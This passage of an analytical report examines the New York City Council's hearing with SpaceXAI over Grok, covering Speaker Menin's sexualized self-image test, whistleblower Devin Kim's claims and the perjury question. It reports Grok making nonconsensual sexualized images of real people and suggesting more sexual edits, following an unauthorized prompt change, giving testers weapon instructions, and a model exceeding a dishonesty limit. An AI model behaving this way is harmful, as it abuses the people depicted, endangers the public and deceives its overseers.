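She announced the lawsuit on 3 June, as Claims Journal's *British Lawmaker Sues Musk's xAI Over Sexualized Grok Images* (2026) reported. Her claim against xAI, as the company was then called, was filed in the High Court in London and alleges misuse of private information and breach of British data protection law. She seeks damages and a formal acknowledgment that the company acted unlawfully. In late July she also asked for an order requiring "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok from making manipulated images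 of her, according to Stanciuc's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (2026).

The main dispute is over who is responsible. In January, Musk placed responsibility on Grok's users. Asato's lawyers argue that the content was possible only because of how the company built and trained Grok. If the court accepts that, a developer could be liable for what its model produces even when a stranger requested it. The company can reply that it forbids such requests and that the user chose to break its rules. That reply is weaker if the company knew that Grok readily carried out such requests.

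The order Asato wants would also be hard to carry out. To block sexual images of one woman, Grok would have to recognize her in any photograph a user uploaded, with or without her name. The company would probably need to keep a record of her face, which raises a privacy problem. Blocking sexual edits of every real person would avoid that. SpaceXAI's policy for users already forbids such edits, so Asato is in effect asking the company to make its software enforce the policy.

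Her case remains an allegation until a court decides it, and because it depends on British law, a ruling would not bind anyone in New York. It gave the Council a detailed example of the harm members were considering, from a person willing to describe it in public. Nobody from SpaceXAI was there on 5 October to respond to her. Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026) reported on 28 October that she still wanted the images deleted and new ones prevented.

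### The threat of court and the agreement

Before the hearing, a spokesperson for Menin's office told Chen that SpaceXAI had responded to the subpoena but was unlikely to send anyone. No public explanation for the company's absence has surfaced, and there is no sign that it asked a court to quash the subpoena.

Menin issued the subpoena a week before SpaceXAI failed to appear, although some later reports reverse the order. Tribuna's *SpaceX comparecerá ante el Concejo de Nueva York* (2026), for instance, describes the subpoena as a response to the company's absence. Because Menin had already subpoenaed the company, its absence was more serious than turning down an invitation. She called it a "direct violation of the subpoena" and said the Council would "pursue this matter in court", meaning that it would ask the State Supreme Court to order the company to appear.

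On Tuesday 13 October the Council announced that SpaceXAI had agreed to testify that Friday at 10 a.m. Menin said the company agreed after the Council made clear that it intended to ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Finally Agrees To Testify* (2026) also reported that the company had faced possible court enforcement. SpaceX did not respond to CNBC's request for comment, so the only account of its motives comes from the Council. The timing supports Menin's account, since the company had resisted an invitation and a subpoena and agreed about a week after she threatened to sue.

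Menin said she was pleased with SpaceXAI's commitment to testify, but 葉 reported that the Council's lawyers would still seek a court order if nobody came. Because SpaceXAI agreed before a judge had ruled, no court decided whether the Council can compel testimony from an AI company based in another state. The next company to receive such a subpoena can still raise any objection SpaceXAI might have raised.

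The second hearing was before the five-member Committee on Technology instead of the full Council. SpaceXAI would be the only AI company answering questions. De La Rosa, who chairs the committee, told CNBC that she expected answers on data privacy, safeguards and whistleblower protections. She thought these issues were more pressing because federal agencies, including the Pentagon, were using Musk's technology.

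SpaceXAI had not publicly named its witness when the Council announced the agreement. The subpoena had asked for Musk or any other representative, so the company could choose someone who had no part in building or testing Grok. It sent a manager from government affairs.

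## What SpaceXAI told the Council on 16 October

Castillo Madrid appeared before the Committee on Technology by video and answered questions under oath. *New York City Council to question SpaceX official over AI safety* (Norman-Diamond and Cirrone, 2026) had named her as the witness a few hours before the hearing was due to begin. *Nueva York exige respuestas claras a SpaceX ante los riesgos* (Montilla, 2026) called her a director, but she is a senior manager.

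Very little of her testimony is public. No transcript of the hearing, written statement from her or account by SpaceXAI has surfaced. The available sources are the Council's news release from that day, which The Riverdale Press quoted, and a few press reports. The quoted parts of the release contain only six of Castillo Madrid's own words. BKReader summarized two of her answers without quoting them. The Spanish news agency EFE focused on Menin's remarks after the testimony. Calibre800's *NY CONSIDERA ‘INACEPTABLES’ LAS EXPLICACIONES DE SPACEX SOBRE LOS RIESGOS* (2026) carried EFE's report, and Montilla's article repeats most of it almost word for word, so the two count as one source.

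The Council both questioned and criticized SpaceXAI's witness, and it had little reason to include her best answers in its release. She may have answered some questions well without anyone reporting it. The published accounts are good evidence for the few statements they attribute to her, but they can't prove that she said nothing about other topics.

### The claim to be focused on safety

SpaceXAI told the Council, in general terms, that it is focused on safety. Even this comes from Menin, who said at the end of her remarks that what she had seen did not match the company's testimony "that they are focused on safety". She was paraphrasing the testimony, and EFE published her words in Spanish, which are translated back into English here. Castillo Madrid's own wording could have been more careful or more specific.

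As Menin reported it, the claim was similar to that of the other four companies, whose witnesses told the Council on 5 October that safety was a priority. It is also nearly impossible to disprove, since almost any company with a safety team could say the same. Members could have tested it by asking how many people work on safety, whether they can delay a release, and when they last did. Devin Kim, a former engineer at the company who testified at the same hearing, gave the committee a figure for safety staff, but no published account mentions one from Castillo Madrid.

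At the earlier hearing, according to Calibre800, Menin had also pressed the companies to promise under oath to hold back any model that failed a safety evaluation, whether run by the company or an outsider. It would have been useful to ask SpaceXAI for the same promise, but the reports don't say whether anyone did. The company's risk framework covers roughly half of that promise, because a bad result from an outside tester would not bind SpaceXAI.

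### Menin's image of herself

In the best-documented exchange, Menin told Castillo Madrid that she had "created a sexualized image of herself within seconds using Grok", in the words of the Council's release. She asked how that was possible given Grok's "strict controls". Castillo Madrid replied that her safety team "could look into that specific instance".

Menin also said Grok had offered her options for making the images more sexual, Montilla reported. According to BKReader, Castillo Madrid did not directly address the images. No account includes an explanation from her of why Grok would make such an offer.

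The reports differ on how Menin presented the test. BKReader wrote that she "demonstrated" during the hearing that Grok could make the image. In the Council's release and EFE's report, she describes a test she had already done. This version is more likely because the release came from her own side. People watching a live demonstration could have noted which app she used and what she typed, which would help anyone who wants to check the result. If she ran the test earlier, only she and whoever was with her know those details, unless the company finds the request in its records.

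It is also unclear who first used the phrase "strict controls", which appears only in Menin's question in the release as quoted. Menin may have been quoting what Castillo Madrid had said a few minutes earlier, or the company's published material. If Castillo Madrid said it under oath, the image contradicted her testimony; otherwise, Menin was asking her to defend a claim she may not have made that day.

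Menin asked how the failure was possible, and Castillo Madrid said only that the team "could" look into it. Examining that one failure could be worthwhile, because with the account name and the time of the request, engineers could see whether a filter had scored the request and let it through or no filter had checked it at all. But Menin's question was about how the controls work, and a useful answer would have covered which checks Grok applies to pictures of real people, and where. A government affairs manager might not know that, but she could still have promised a written answer by a certain date. The published accounts mention no such promise.

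The company had months to prepare for the question. In January, Maryland's attorney general and 33 others signed a letter demanding "additional action" from xAI to stop Grok from generating nonconsensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material (Fortune, 2026). The City of Baltimore had sued over Grok by the end of March.

The company also had a financial reason to say little. The OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its database of AI incidents, puts SpaceX's reserve for potential litigation losses at more than $500 million. This may explain the company's cautious answer, which still gave the Council little information.

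### What the test establishes

If Menin described the test accurately, Grok's safeguards failed at least once. The company's ban on sexual edits has no exception for consent, so it applied even though Menin was asking for a picture of herself. Unless Grok had confirmed who was using the account, a stranger with the same photograph would probably have got the same result.

We can learn much less from one success about how often the safeguards fail. Suppose Grok lets through one such request in 20. Someone who tries once has a 5% chance of success, but someone who tries ten times has a 40% chance of at least one success. Menin's "within seconds" suggests that she needed very few attempts, though it may refer only to how quickly the picture appeared. If she did succeed on her first try, a very low failure rate, such as one in 1,000, is hard to believe. But a first-try success would be unremarkable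 at a failure rate of either 30% or 90%, so we still couldn't tell whether the safeguards usually work.

There is also a selection problem, because people tend to talk about a test like this when it works. If Grok had refused, Menin would probably have asked about something else, and nobody would have heard about the attempt. Other people may have tried the same thing that week and been refused.

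Measuring the rate would take a much larger test. Testers would need photographs of volunteers, a fixed list of requests and a rule for deciding which results count as sexualized, and they would have to record every refusal and every success. About 400 requests would give a figure accurate to within roughly five percentage points. The 67% success rate that Reuters reporters found in late January came from far fewer requests and has a margin of error of about 14 points. Menin's result is consistent with that rate persisting into the autumn, but also with a large improvement that left some gaps.

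The test also does not show which part of Grok failed. Menin could have used the Grok account on X, the phone app or the website. If she used X, the restriction xAI announced in January did not work. If she used the app, there may have been no equivalent safeguard, and the fault would lie in the decision about where to apply it. No published account says which she used, when she ran the test, or whether she uploaded a photograph or simply gave Grok her name. The test may therefore have come before or after 21 September, when SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7 with what it called a new set of safeguards.

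It also matters which settings Menin used. According to the OECD entry, SpaceX told investors that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes had reduced safety filters. If Menin had switched on one of these, sexual output would be less surprising, although the ban on sexual images of real people should still have applied. If she was using the ordinary settings, the failure was worse. Two state attorneys general have since made Grok's settings an issue in lawsuits against several of Musk's companies. ABC 10 News San Diego's *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reported the suits on 23 November.

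The offer to make the pictures more sexual is in some ways more revealing than the pictures. Any filter will miss some requests, and a single bad picture might be one of those misses. The offer is harder to explain that way because Menin had not asked for it. The reports don't describe what the options looked like. If they were buttons in the app, somebody at the company designed them, and the question is why they appeared beside a picture of a real person. If Grok's language model wrote them as suggestions, those suggestions encouraged a user to break the company's own rules. Castillo Madrid's safety team could have quickly found out which they were, since the designers would know about any button and the company's records might show any suggestion.

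### Moderation and privacy

De La Rosa gave the broadest account of what went unanswered. According to The Riverdale Press, she said the AI companies had been "unable to produce answers to basic questions" about privacy, guardrails, whistleblower protections and the risk of rogue AI. The newspaper's headline applies her remark to SpaceXAI, but her reported words were about AI companies in the plural, so she may also have meant the witnesses of 5 October. The individual questions and answers on most of these subjects are not public, and her remark is the only evidence of how Castillo Madrid handled them.

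SpaceXAI's only recorded answer on moderation was its offer to look into Menin's picture. Most people who find such a picture of themselves cannot raise it with a company representative under oath and have to use the ordinary complaint channels. Reports of the hearing include no figures for complaints, removal times or closed accounts.

Oddly, Menin was the one who broke the company's written rules, by asking for a sexualized picture of a real person, though nobody suggested suspending her account.

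SpaceXAI has previously said that it monitors Grok's output continuously. In May 2025, Grok began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa under unrelated posts on X, including one about HBO changing its name. Teslarati's *xAI tackles Grok’s unsolicited responses after unauthorized change* reported that xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt and said it now had a 24-hour monitoring team. Seven months later, Grok was publishing thousands of sexualized pictures an hour. Either the team was not looking at images, or it saw them and could not stop them, or the company had decided to allow them. Castillo Madrid could have said which, or found out, and could have said whether the team still exists, but there is no sign that the subject came up.

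De La Rosa had said in advance that she wanted to hear about privacy, among other subjects. For an image tool, the basic questions are whether the company keeps uploaded photographs, for how long, who can look at them, and whether it uses them to train later models. These questions matter most to people who never agreed to any terms, such as someone whose picture is uploaded by a colleague. The risk framework does not cover privacy, and the acceptable use policy does not cover the storage of photographs.

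The reply to Menin touches on this by accident. If the safety team could look into her case without her help, SpaceXAI must keep a record that links each account to its requests and the results. Such records are essential for investigating abuse, but they are also a collection of intimate pictures, many of people who don't know the pictures exist, and a leak would hurt those people again. If the company doesn't keep such records, the team could have investigated only with Menin's own copy, and the offer was worth less than it sounded. Asking whether SpaceXAI keeps these records would have produced a useful answer either way.

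### Whistleblowers

The committee wanted to know how SpaceXAI treats employees who raise safety concerns. One of its witnesses, Kim, says the company fired him for raising them. In June, Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) had reported on a lawsuit in which a former xAI engineer made the same claim. Castillo Madrid testified that she was unaware of Kim's dismissal and his allegations, according to BKReader, while EFE reported that she avoided commenting on the dismissal.

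She could have described the company's general rules without knowing anything about Kim. Employees who think a model is unsafe need to know whom to tell, whether they can report it anonymously and how they would be protected. The company may have abandoned the promises it cut from its framework in June, or moved them to an internal handbook. The published accounts don't show whether members asked her which it had done.

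### AI outside its operators' control

De La Rosa's list ended with "rogue AI", which is roughly what SpaceXAI's framework calls loss of control. No report mentions Castillo Madrid being asked about it or answering.

On this subject, she could have drawn on a written policy. The framework allows for a temporary shutdown, so members could have pressed her on who can order one, how long it takes, and whether it would cover the versions of Grok that businesses and federal agencies use.

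On xAI's account, the "white genocide" episode happened because someone altered Grok's standing instructions without permission, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, and Grok followed them. Training a model to obey its operators more reliably would not have helped, because Grok was already doing what its instructions said. A rule that nobody can alter the instructions alone could have prevented it. A company can describe such a rule publicly without revealing trade secrets, and a government affairs manager can learn it quickly.

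## Why Menin called the testimony not credible

Most of Menin's harshest words about the testimony were published only in Spanish. EFE released its report on the afternoon of the hearing, and ABC Color published it, credited to the agency, as *Nueva York considera "inaceptables" las explicaciones de SpaceX sobre los riesgos* (2026). The report quotes three of her judgments, only one of which appears in the English reports by BKReader and The Riverdale Press.

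| EFE's Spanish | Translation | Menin's own English |
|---|---|---|
| "total y completamente insatisfactorias" | totally and completely unsatisfactory | None has surfaced |
| "inaceptables" | unacceptable | "simply unacceptable" |
| "poco creíbles" | hardly credible | None has surfaced |
| "no es creíble" | is not credible | None has surfaced |
| "extremadamente preocupante" | extremely worrying | None has surfaced |

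"Poco creíbles" is a little softer than "not credible", since it leaves room for believing some of what a witness said. But Calibre800, which printed more of EFE's text, also has Menin ending her remarks with "no es creíble". "Not credible" is therefore a fair translation of her verdict, even if she used some other phrase in English. Calling an answer "not credible" means not believing it, whereas "simply unacceptable" can also describe a truthful answer that tells the listener almost nothing.

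The judgment that the testimony was not credible was Menin's own, and there is no record of a vote on it. In the New York City Council's listing, the headline of its release records only that SpaceXAI testified after the Council's first subpoena to a private actor. The subheading of Montilla's article overstates the matter by describing regulators as unconvinced by the company's "safety reports", because the Council does not regulate AI companies and Menin was judging a witness's testimony.

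The Council publishes findings when its investigators have them, but none about SpaceXAI have appeared. That autumn, it announced preliminary findings of deceptive marketing and unusually heavy losses among young users on prediction markets, platforms where people bet on future events. According to the New York City Council, a state judge then referred to those findings in temporarily barring one platform, Kalshi, from letting New Yorkers under 21 trade on sports.

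### Effort and results

SpaceXAI had told the Council that it was focused on safety. According to EFE, Menin thought that the facts about Grok and the testimony of a former employee, Devin Kim, contradicted this. The facts were the sexualized image of herself that she had made with Grok and the thousands of such images of women and minors, made without consent, that circulate online. She also found it extremely worrying that Castillo Madrid had avoided commenting on Kim's dismissal.

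The images are weaker evidence against the company's claim than they may seem, because a company can be "focused on safety" and still fail to prevent them. Many of the images in circulation could also date from the previous winter, so their presence online is weak evidence of how Grok behaved in October.

Still, repeated failures of the same kind eventually count against a company's claim to be making an effort. Sexual edits of real people were SpaceXAI's best-known failure, and the company had announced a block in January. Anyone on its staff could have tried the same test as Menin. The failure was still there when she tried it, which suggests that nobody had checked thoroughly, or that somebody had and the company had not acted on the result.

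But outsiders can't tell these explanations apart by looking at pictures. Kim was the only witness known to have given an inside account of how SpaceXAI staffed its safety work and how managers responded to warnings.

### Devin Kim and his lawsuit

Kim joined xAI in 2024 and held a key leadership position within months, according to his legal complaint, which Reuters described in Claims Journal. EFE called him one of the company's first employees, though xAI had existed since March 2023. Mullick (2026) reported in *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns* that he worked in post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main collection of text. Post-training includes refusal training, so Kim was well placed to know how much refusal training Grok received.

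In the complaint, Kim says that Musk expected xAI to do appropriate safety testing, but that Kim's supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, disregarded those instructions. Kim says Ba rejected his requests for safeguards and abruptly fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to the company's leaders on AI safety.

According to *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026), Kim also told the Council that his boss, Ba, had called safety work useless because AI would kill everyone anyway, and that the company had pressed him to bypass safety features. Kang's article followed a report by the local television station PIX11 and was translated from Korean, so its quotations are only approximate. If Ba did call safety work useless, he may have meant it seriously or as a bleak joke, and the difference would matter a good deal in court.

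Kim sued xAI and SpaceX on 9 June 2026 in California state court, in Santa Clara County according to Kang. He accuses them of retaliation and wrongful discharge. He wants unspecified compensatory and punitive damages, and a declaration that the companies broke California's laws protecting employees who report unlawful or unsafe practices. SpaceX bought xAI after Ba fired him but before he sued.

The filing came three days before SpaceX's planned public share sale, which was expected to raise about $75 billion, according to the Daily Journal's *Former xAI engineer alleges retaliation over AI safety warnings*. The timing drew attention and put pressure on the company, but it isn't evidence for or against the allegations.

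Neither company immediately answered Reuters, and Mullick found no public response from them. Neither report includes a reply from Ba, who had left by then along with the other founding researchers. Kim testified four months later. Kang's report at that time mentioned the lawsuit but no ruling or settlement, so Menin was apparently relying on allegations that no court had yet tested.

Those allegations are hard to prove. California's main whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. An employee who warns only that a product is dangerous may not qualify. That is probably why Kim argues in the complaint that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts". If he shows that his warnings contributed to his dismissal, the companies will have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that xAI would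 have fired him anyway. His dismissal just before a safety presentation looks suspicious, but xAI could have fired him over a quarrel about something else. Ba's messages from that month would be much better evidence than the date.

The basic outline is better supported. Kim worked on Grok and sued over his dismissal, and no report shows the company disputing that he held the job or lost it. His account of why he lost it, and of his conversations with Ba, rests on his word.

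Kim also has reasons to make the company look bad. He is asking it for money, and he is now president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit focused on AI's dangers, which announced his appointment about a week before he sued. But the center is not obviously hostile to the company, since its director, Dan Hendrycks, was advising xAI when it launched in 2023. Kim had also made his main allegations in court three months before the Council began its inquiry, so he did not invent them for Menin. And, as Mullick noted, he does not chiefly blame Musk. If he had only wanted publicity, he probably would have, because Musk is better known.

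Kim's description of Musk complicates Menin's use of his testimony. If Musk wanted safety testing and one manager obstructed it, the company's attitude might have improved once that manager left. Castillo Madrid could have argued this, but there is no sign that she did. The argument would have been awkward for the company, which is defending itself in a lawsuit that depends on what the manager did.

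### Three of 200

According to BKReader, Kim told the Council that only three of the company's 200 technical employees worked on safety training while he was there. This is the most direct evidence in the published coverage of the hearing on whether the company was focused on safety.

Kim's count may leave out people who worked on safeguards other than safety training, such as those who built filters, tested models for dangerous knowledge or removed posts from X. It also describes a period that ended in September 2025, and the company released several new models and announced new safeguards between then and the hearing. Castillo Madrid referred to a safety team, but no account gives its size.

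Three people is very few for the work described. They would have had to teach Grok to refuse requests about weapons, fraud, child abuse and suicide in several languages, and to do it again for each new model. However, there is no agreed figure for how many people a company should employ on safety training, and a few good engineers with the power to stop a release may achieve more than 50 without it.

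The company's public record from Kim's last months fits his description. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a safety report, and in August it released a programming model that exceeded the company's own limit on dishonesty. Those episodes make it easier to believe that safety staff had little influence over releases, but they don't confirm the number, because a company with 100 safety engineers could have made the same choices.

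SpaceXAI could quickly check the number in its personnel records. If the true figure was 30, saying so would have badly damaged Kim's credibility, yet no account of the hearing includes a correction. The company's silence is only weak evidence that he was right, since lawyers often tell companies being sued not to discuss the plaintiff's claims. But the current size of the team was not part of Kim's case, and the company could have disclosed it without discussing him.

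### "Tasteful nudes"

According to EFE, Kim testified that the company considered "desnudos de buen gusto" acceptable. The obvious translation is "tasteful nudes", and Kim may well have used those words, but the English original has not surfaced. EFE then quotes Menin calling it "realmente chocante, ofensivo y totalmente inaceptable" (really shocking, offensive and totally unacceptable) and links her anger to the images circulating online. It is unclear whether she was reacting to Kim's phrase, the images or both.

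The phrase leaves out whose nudes these were. A company can lawfully offer software that draws nude adults who don't exist, and SpaceXAI openly advertised a "spicy" mode. Many people would dislike such a product, but offering it would not contradict a claim to care about safety. A rule that allowed tasteful nudes of real people would be much worse, because even a flattering nude of a colleague is an abuse of her if she never agreed to it.

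The published accounts don't establish which rule Kim meant, who set it or whether anyone wrote it down. If it was still in force when he left in September 2025, it may have influenced how the company built the image tools that caused the problem that winter. But he left before the company announced its January block and issued its August 2026 policy, which forbids undressing real people. His testimony is therefore better evidence about how the problem arose than about the rules on the day of the hearing.

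The accusation may also have been new to the company. Reuters and Mullick mention discrimination and weapons in their descriptions of Kim's complaint, but not sexual images. If Castillo Madrid first heard about tasteful nudes at the hearing, she could hardly have been expected to explain a decision made more than a year earlier. But she should still have been able to state the current rule, which was on the company's website.

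Even so, Menin was right to take the claim seriously. Engineers can try to fix a filter that misses a nude by mistake, but better engineering would not help if managers had decided that some nudes were acceptable. Such a decision would be evidence of what the company wanted, which Menin's own test could not provide. The committee could have asked for the written guidelines that the company gave to the people who trained and graded Grok's images, and for their dates.

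### Bombs and biological weapons

Kim testified that he had helped build the systems used to train Grok and had warned that it could help people make bombs and biological weapons, according to Kang. This is consistent with his complaint. The Daily Journal lists discrimination, misinformation and misuse in developing dangerous weapons among the risks he says he warned about, and Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* also mentions bias. The consistency suggests that Kim has not changed his story, but it does not corroborate his account, because he is the only source.

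There is separate evidence that the danger was real. In July 2025, two months before Kim's dismissal, outside testers got Grok 4 to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail and, less often, a toxin. Explaining how to make a Molotov cocktail is far from helping someone build a biological weapon, but the model was plainly giving answers that its developers had meant it to refuse. By that December, xAI's risk framework limited how many restricted biology and chemistry questions a model could answer, so the company had evidently accepted that the problem Kim described needed attention.

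Kim says he raised the danger and his supervisor dismissed it, but his account remains unproved. Emails, meeting notes or the slides for his presentation could show whom he warned and when, and the companies may have to produce them in the lawsuit.

SpaceXAI also had a better answer on weapons than on images. Grok 4.6 had done very well on weapons requests in the company's own tests and in an outside one, and Castillo Madrid could have cited these results without discussing Kim. They would not have shown that Kim was wrong about 2025, but they would have been some evidence that the company had since worked on the problem. Menin did not mention weapons in the remarks that EFE reported, and her verdict seems to have depended much more on Grok's images and on what the witness said about Kim.

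### The accusation of lying

Published accounts of Castillo Madrid's answer about Kim differ. BKReader reported that she was unaware of his dismissal and allegations, while EFE reported that she avoided commenting. According to Kang, Castillo Madrid was asked about the firing and said she did not know about that incident.

If BKReader is right, she made a claim about her own knowledge, which could be true or false. If EFE's description is more accurate, she declined to discuss a subject, which may be evasive but is not a lie. Kang's version falls somewhere between the two. Someone who had seen a headline about the lawsuit but did not know what had happened between Kim and Ba might say that she did not know about the incident.

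After the hearing, Menin told reporters that she believed Castillo Madrid was lying even under oath. Kang describes the remark as raising the possibility of perjury. His text is a translation of a Korean account of PIX11's report, so Menin's exact English words are uncertain, and the reports by BKReader, The Riverdale Press and Calibre800 do not include the remark. The charge is still far more serious than her criticisms of the company's testimony, because it accuses a named employee of something that could be a crime.

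Kang does not report what Menin based this judgment on. Menin may have had undisclosed information, such as a document or a private conversation with a current employee, since she had invited staff to contact her in confidence. More likely, she simply found the answer impossible to believe. She also had a political interest because she was promoting a bill to reward whistleblowers at AI companies, and the company's claim that it had never heard of its own whistleblower strengthened the case for the bill.

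Castillo Madrid's answer was plausible, because she could easily have known nothing about why Kim was fired. She works in government affairs, dealing with officials and lawmakers, and the company had more than 1,200 employees in 2025. Companies usually keep dismissals and lawsuits among managers, personnel staff and lawyers. Ba had fired Kim more than a year before the hearing, and Castillo Madrid may not even have been working there at the time.

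It is harder to believe that she had never heard of his allegations. Reuters, TechCrunch and The Guardian all covered the lawsuit in June, days before a closely watched share sale. The lawsuit concerned the safety of Grok, the subject of the hearing, and De La Rosa had said publicly that she expected answers about whistleblower protections. Anyone preparing a witness for that hearing would have found the lawsuit within minutes by searching the news.

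The order of the testimony also affects whether Castillo Madrid could truthfully have said that she was unaware of Kim's allegations, but the published accounts don't give it. If Kim spoke first and she was watching, she had just heard the allegations, so her statement could be true only if she meant that she had been unaware until that day. This problem doesn't arise if she spoke first.

Menin's suspicion was therefore reasonable, but the public evidence was not enough to say that Castillo Madrid lied. She may have known about the lawsuit and denied it, or she may have meant only that she had no personal knowledge of the dismissal, which is how a cautious lawyer would have advised her to answer.

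### What a perjury case would need

Under New York law, a prosecutor would have to prove that Castillo Madrid intentionally said something she did not believe. Since her answer was about her own knowledge, showing that Ba fired Kim, or that Kim's allegations are true, would not be enough. The prosecutor would need evidence of what she knew on 16 October, such as an email to her about the lawsuit or a briefing note that named Kim. Kim could provide little such evidence unless the two had been in contact.

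New York also does not let a jury find a statement false on the uncorroborated word of one witness. If a colleague remembered discussing Kim with her, prosecutors would still need other evidence to support that recollection. This rule protects people from being convicted because somebody with a grudge contradicts them, and it makes lies about what a person knew particularly hard to prosecute when nobody wrote anything down.

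Whether Castillo Madrid answered truthfully depends on the exact question she was asked. If she had read every article about the lawsuit, she could still truthfully answer no to "Do you know why he was fired?" but not to "Have you heard of Devin Kim's allegations?" A prosecutor would start with the recording, and a newspaper's summary of the exchange would be of little use.

The easiest thing to prove would probably be that the answer was material, meaning it could affect the committee's inquiry, because the committee was examining how AI companies treat employees who raise concerns. An immaterial lie under oath would still be a misdemeanor.

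No referral to a prosecutor is known to have followed. On its *Press Releases* page, the New York City Council announced no referral or other step against Castillo Madrid in the weeks after the hearing and into early December. A prosecutor could open a case without being asked. The Council could also have written to a district attorney privately, but Menin has usually publicized her investigations.

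### Sending a witness who did not know

If Castillo Madrid was telling the truth, Menin should have directed the complaint at the people who sent her to testify. The subpoena let SpaceXAI choose its representative, and the company chose someone who, by her own account, knew nothing about its best-known safety whistleblower.

Courts have long dealt with this problem. In a federal civil lawsuit, one side can require a company to provide a witness on a list of subjects. The company must prepare that person to give the information it has or can reasonably obtain, so the witness can't answer only from memory. This keeps a company from withholding information by sending someone who doesn't know it.

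That rule did not bind SpaceXAI at a Council hearing, and no published account of the subpoena mentions a list of subjects. But De La Rosa had named privacy, safeguards and whistleblower protections before the hearing, so the company had fair warning of what members wanted to discuss. Preparing one manager on those three subjects would not have taken long.

The company had a good reason not to discuss Kim's case. Anything Castillo Madrid said about it under oath could have been useful to his lawyers, and she might have harmed the company by guessing. But she could have acknowledged that a former employee had sued, declined to comment on the pending case, and explained how employees could report concerns. Menin would probably still have been dissatisfied, but she would have had little reason to call her answer a lie.

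Like SpaceXAI, three of the four companies that testified on 5 October had sent policy specialists, and those witnesses had also left questions unanswered. But SpaceXAI faced questions about a known failure and a named employee, for which general knowledge of AI policy was little help.

No published account of the hearing quotes anyone from SpaceXAI defending its witness afterwards. The company's best defense would have been that Kim is suing it, that he was describing conditions more than a year old, that the manager he blames has left, and that its later models did better in tests of dangerous requests. Castillo Madrid had also offered to have the safety team look into Menin's image. That defense would have been a reasonable answer to Kim, but it would not have explained how Grok could still sexualize a picture of the Speaker.

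### De La Rosa's complaint

Carmen De La Rosa, who chaired the hearing, made a different criticism. According to The Riverdale Press, she said the Council had given AI companies an opportunity to build trust with New Yorkers, but they had failed to answer its basic questions. She did not accuse anyone of dishonesty.

Her criticism is easier to support than Menin's, because anyone with the recording can check whether a witness answered, while showing that an answer is false requires knowing the truth. A company should also be able to answer basic questions of this kind without revealing secrets.

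De La Rosa concluded from the missing answers that the companies cannot regulate themselves. Menin similarly said that "self-regulation is not enough" and that the testimony showed the need for governments around the world to require safeguards. These conclusions don't follow from the hearing alone, because a government affairs manager's answers depend partly on how well the manager was briefed and can make a company seem more or less careful than it is.

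The company's record gives them a better argument. SpaceXAI set its own limit on dishonesty, released a model that exceeded it, and later removed the limit. It also banned undressing real people, but Grok did not reliably follow the ban. When a company writes the rules, grades the results and can change either, outsiders depend on it to explain what it has done. SpaceXAI testified only after a subpoena and a threat to go to court, and its witness could explain very little.

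De La Rosa's account also makes it less likely that Castillo Madrid lied. If she could not answer basic questions about privacy and guardrails, which she had no obvious reason to avoid, she may have been just as uninformed about Kim. She could still have known about his lawsuit and denied it, but the simpler explanation is that SpaceXAI sent a witness who knew little about most of what the committee wanted to ask.

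## What the Council planned and what has happened since

After the hearing, De La Rosa said her committee had letters prepared and would pursue more legislation and advocacy against "companies who do not believe they must answer to New Yorkers", The Riverdale Press reported. By early December 2026, neither the letters nor any replies had become public, and no vote on the AI bills had been reported.

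It isn't clear that the committee ever sent the letters. SpaceXAI could ignore a letter without penalty. But a letter suits the problem the committee had on 16 October, because a company whose witness does not know an answer can get it from an engineer and put it in writing. If the company refuses, the committee has a better case for demanding the records by subpoena.

Advocacy can include nonbinding resolutions, in which the Council asks another government to act. In November 2025, for example, the New York City Council called on Congress to add long-term care to Medicare.

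Most of the legislation was already under way when SpaceXAI testified. Menin had announced a package of AI bills on 25 September, and the Committee of the Whole took them up on 5 October along with some older bills.

| Proposal | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up letters | Seek further answers from companies | Prepared by late October; no letter or reply published |
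| Intro. 504 | Let elected officials and candidates forbid AI depictions of themselves | Laid over in committee |
| Intro. 2605 | Pay whistleblowers a share of fines | Discussed on 5 October; no reported vote |
| Rest of Menin's package | Require outside testing, allow lawsuits, and more | Discussed on 5 October; no reported vote |
| Intro. 919 | Create an AI complaints office in the city's consumer agency | In committee; no reported vote |

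"Laid over" means the committee considered the bill and postponed a vote. A bill needs 26 of the Council's 51 votes to pass, and the mayor can then veto it. Two months without a vote is not unusual, but the Council did act on another technology issue in that time. On 12 November it voted overwhelmingly to ban companies from using personal data to charge customers different prices for the same goods, according to Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*.

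### Intro. 504: depictions of elected officials

Deputy Speaker Nantasha Williams introduced Intro. 504 on 29 January 2026, weeks after Grok's sexualized images became a scandal, but a bill with the same summary dates from February 2025. That earlier bill, listed in intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 1196* (2025), lapsed at the end of the 2025 session.

According to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 504* (2026), an elected official or a candidate can notify the owner of a generative AI system in writing that they do not authorize it to produce manipulated audio, photos or videos of them. The owner must then adopt methods to stop users from making any. An owner that breaks the law commits a misdemeanor and faces a fine of up to $2,500 per depiction, and the official can also ask a court for an injunction. The owner is not responsible for media that a third party processes outside its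 control. The summary doesn't mention a city agency responsible for enforcement. District attorneys normally prosecute misdemeanors in New York.

The bill could have applied to the picture Menin made of herself, but only if she had first sent SpaceXAI a notice. The maximum fine for that one picture would have been trivial for the company, though fines for 1,000 pictures could reach $2.5 million. The case would also have been awkward to prosecute because Menin had requested the picture herself.

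Almost nobody else affected by Grok's images would have benefited, because most of the women and children in them are not officials or candidates. The bill would give the Speaker a protection that her constituents lack. Jess Asato is an elected official in Britain, and it is unclear from the summary whether the bill covers foreign legislators.

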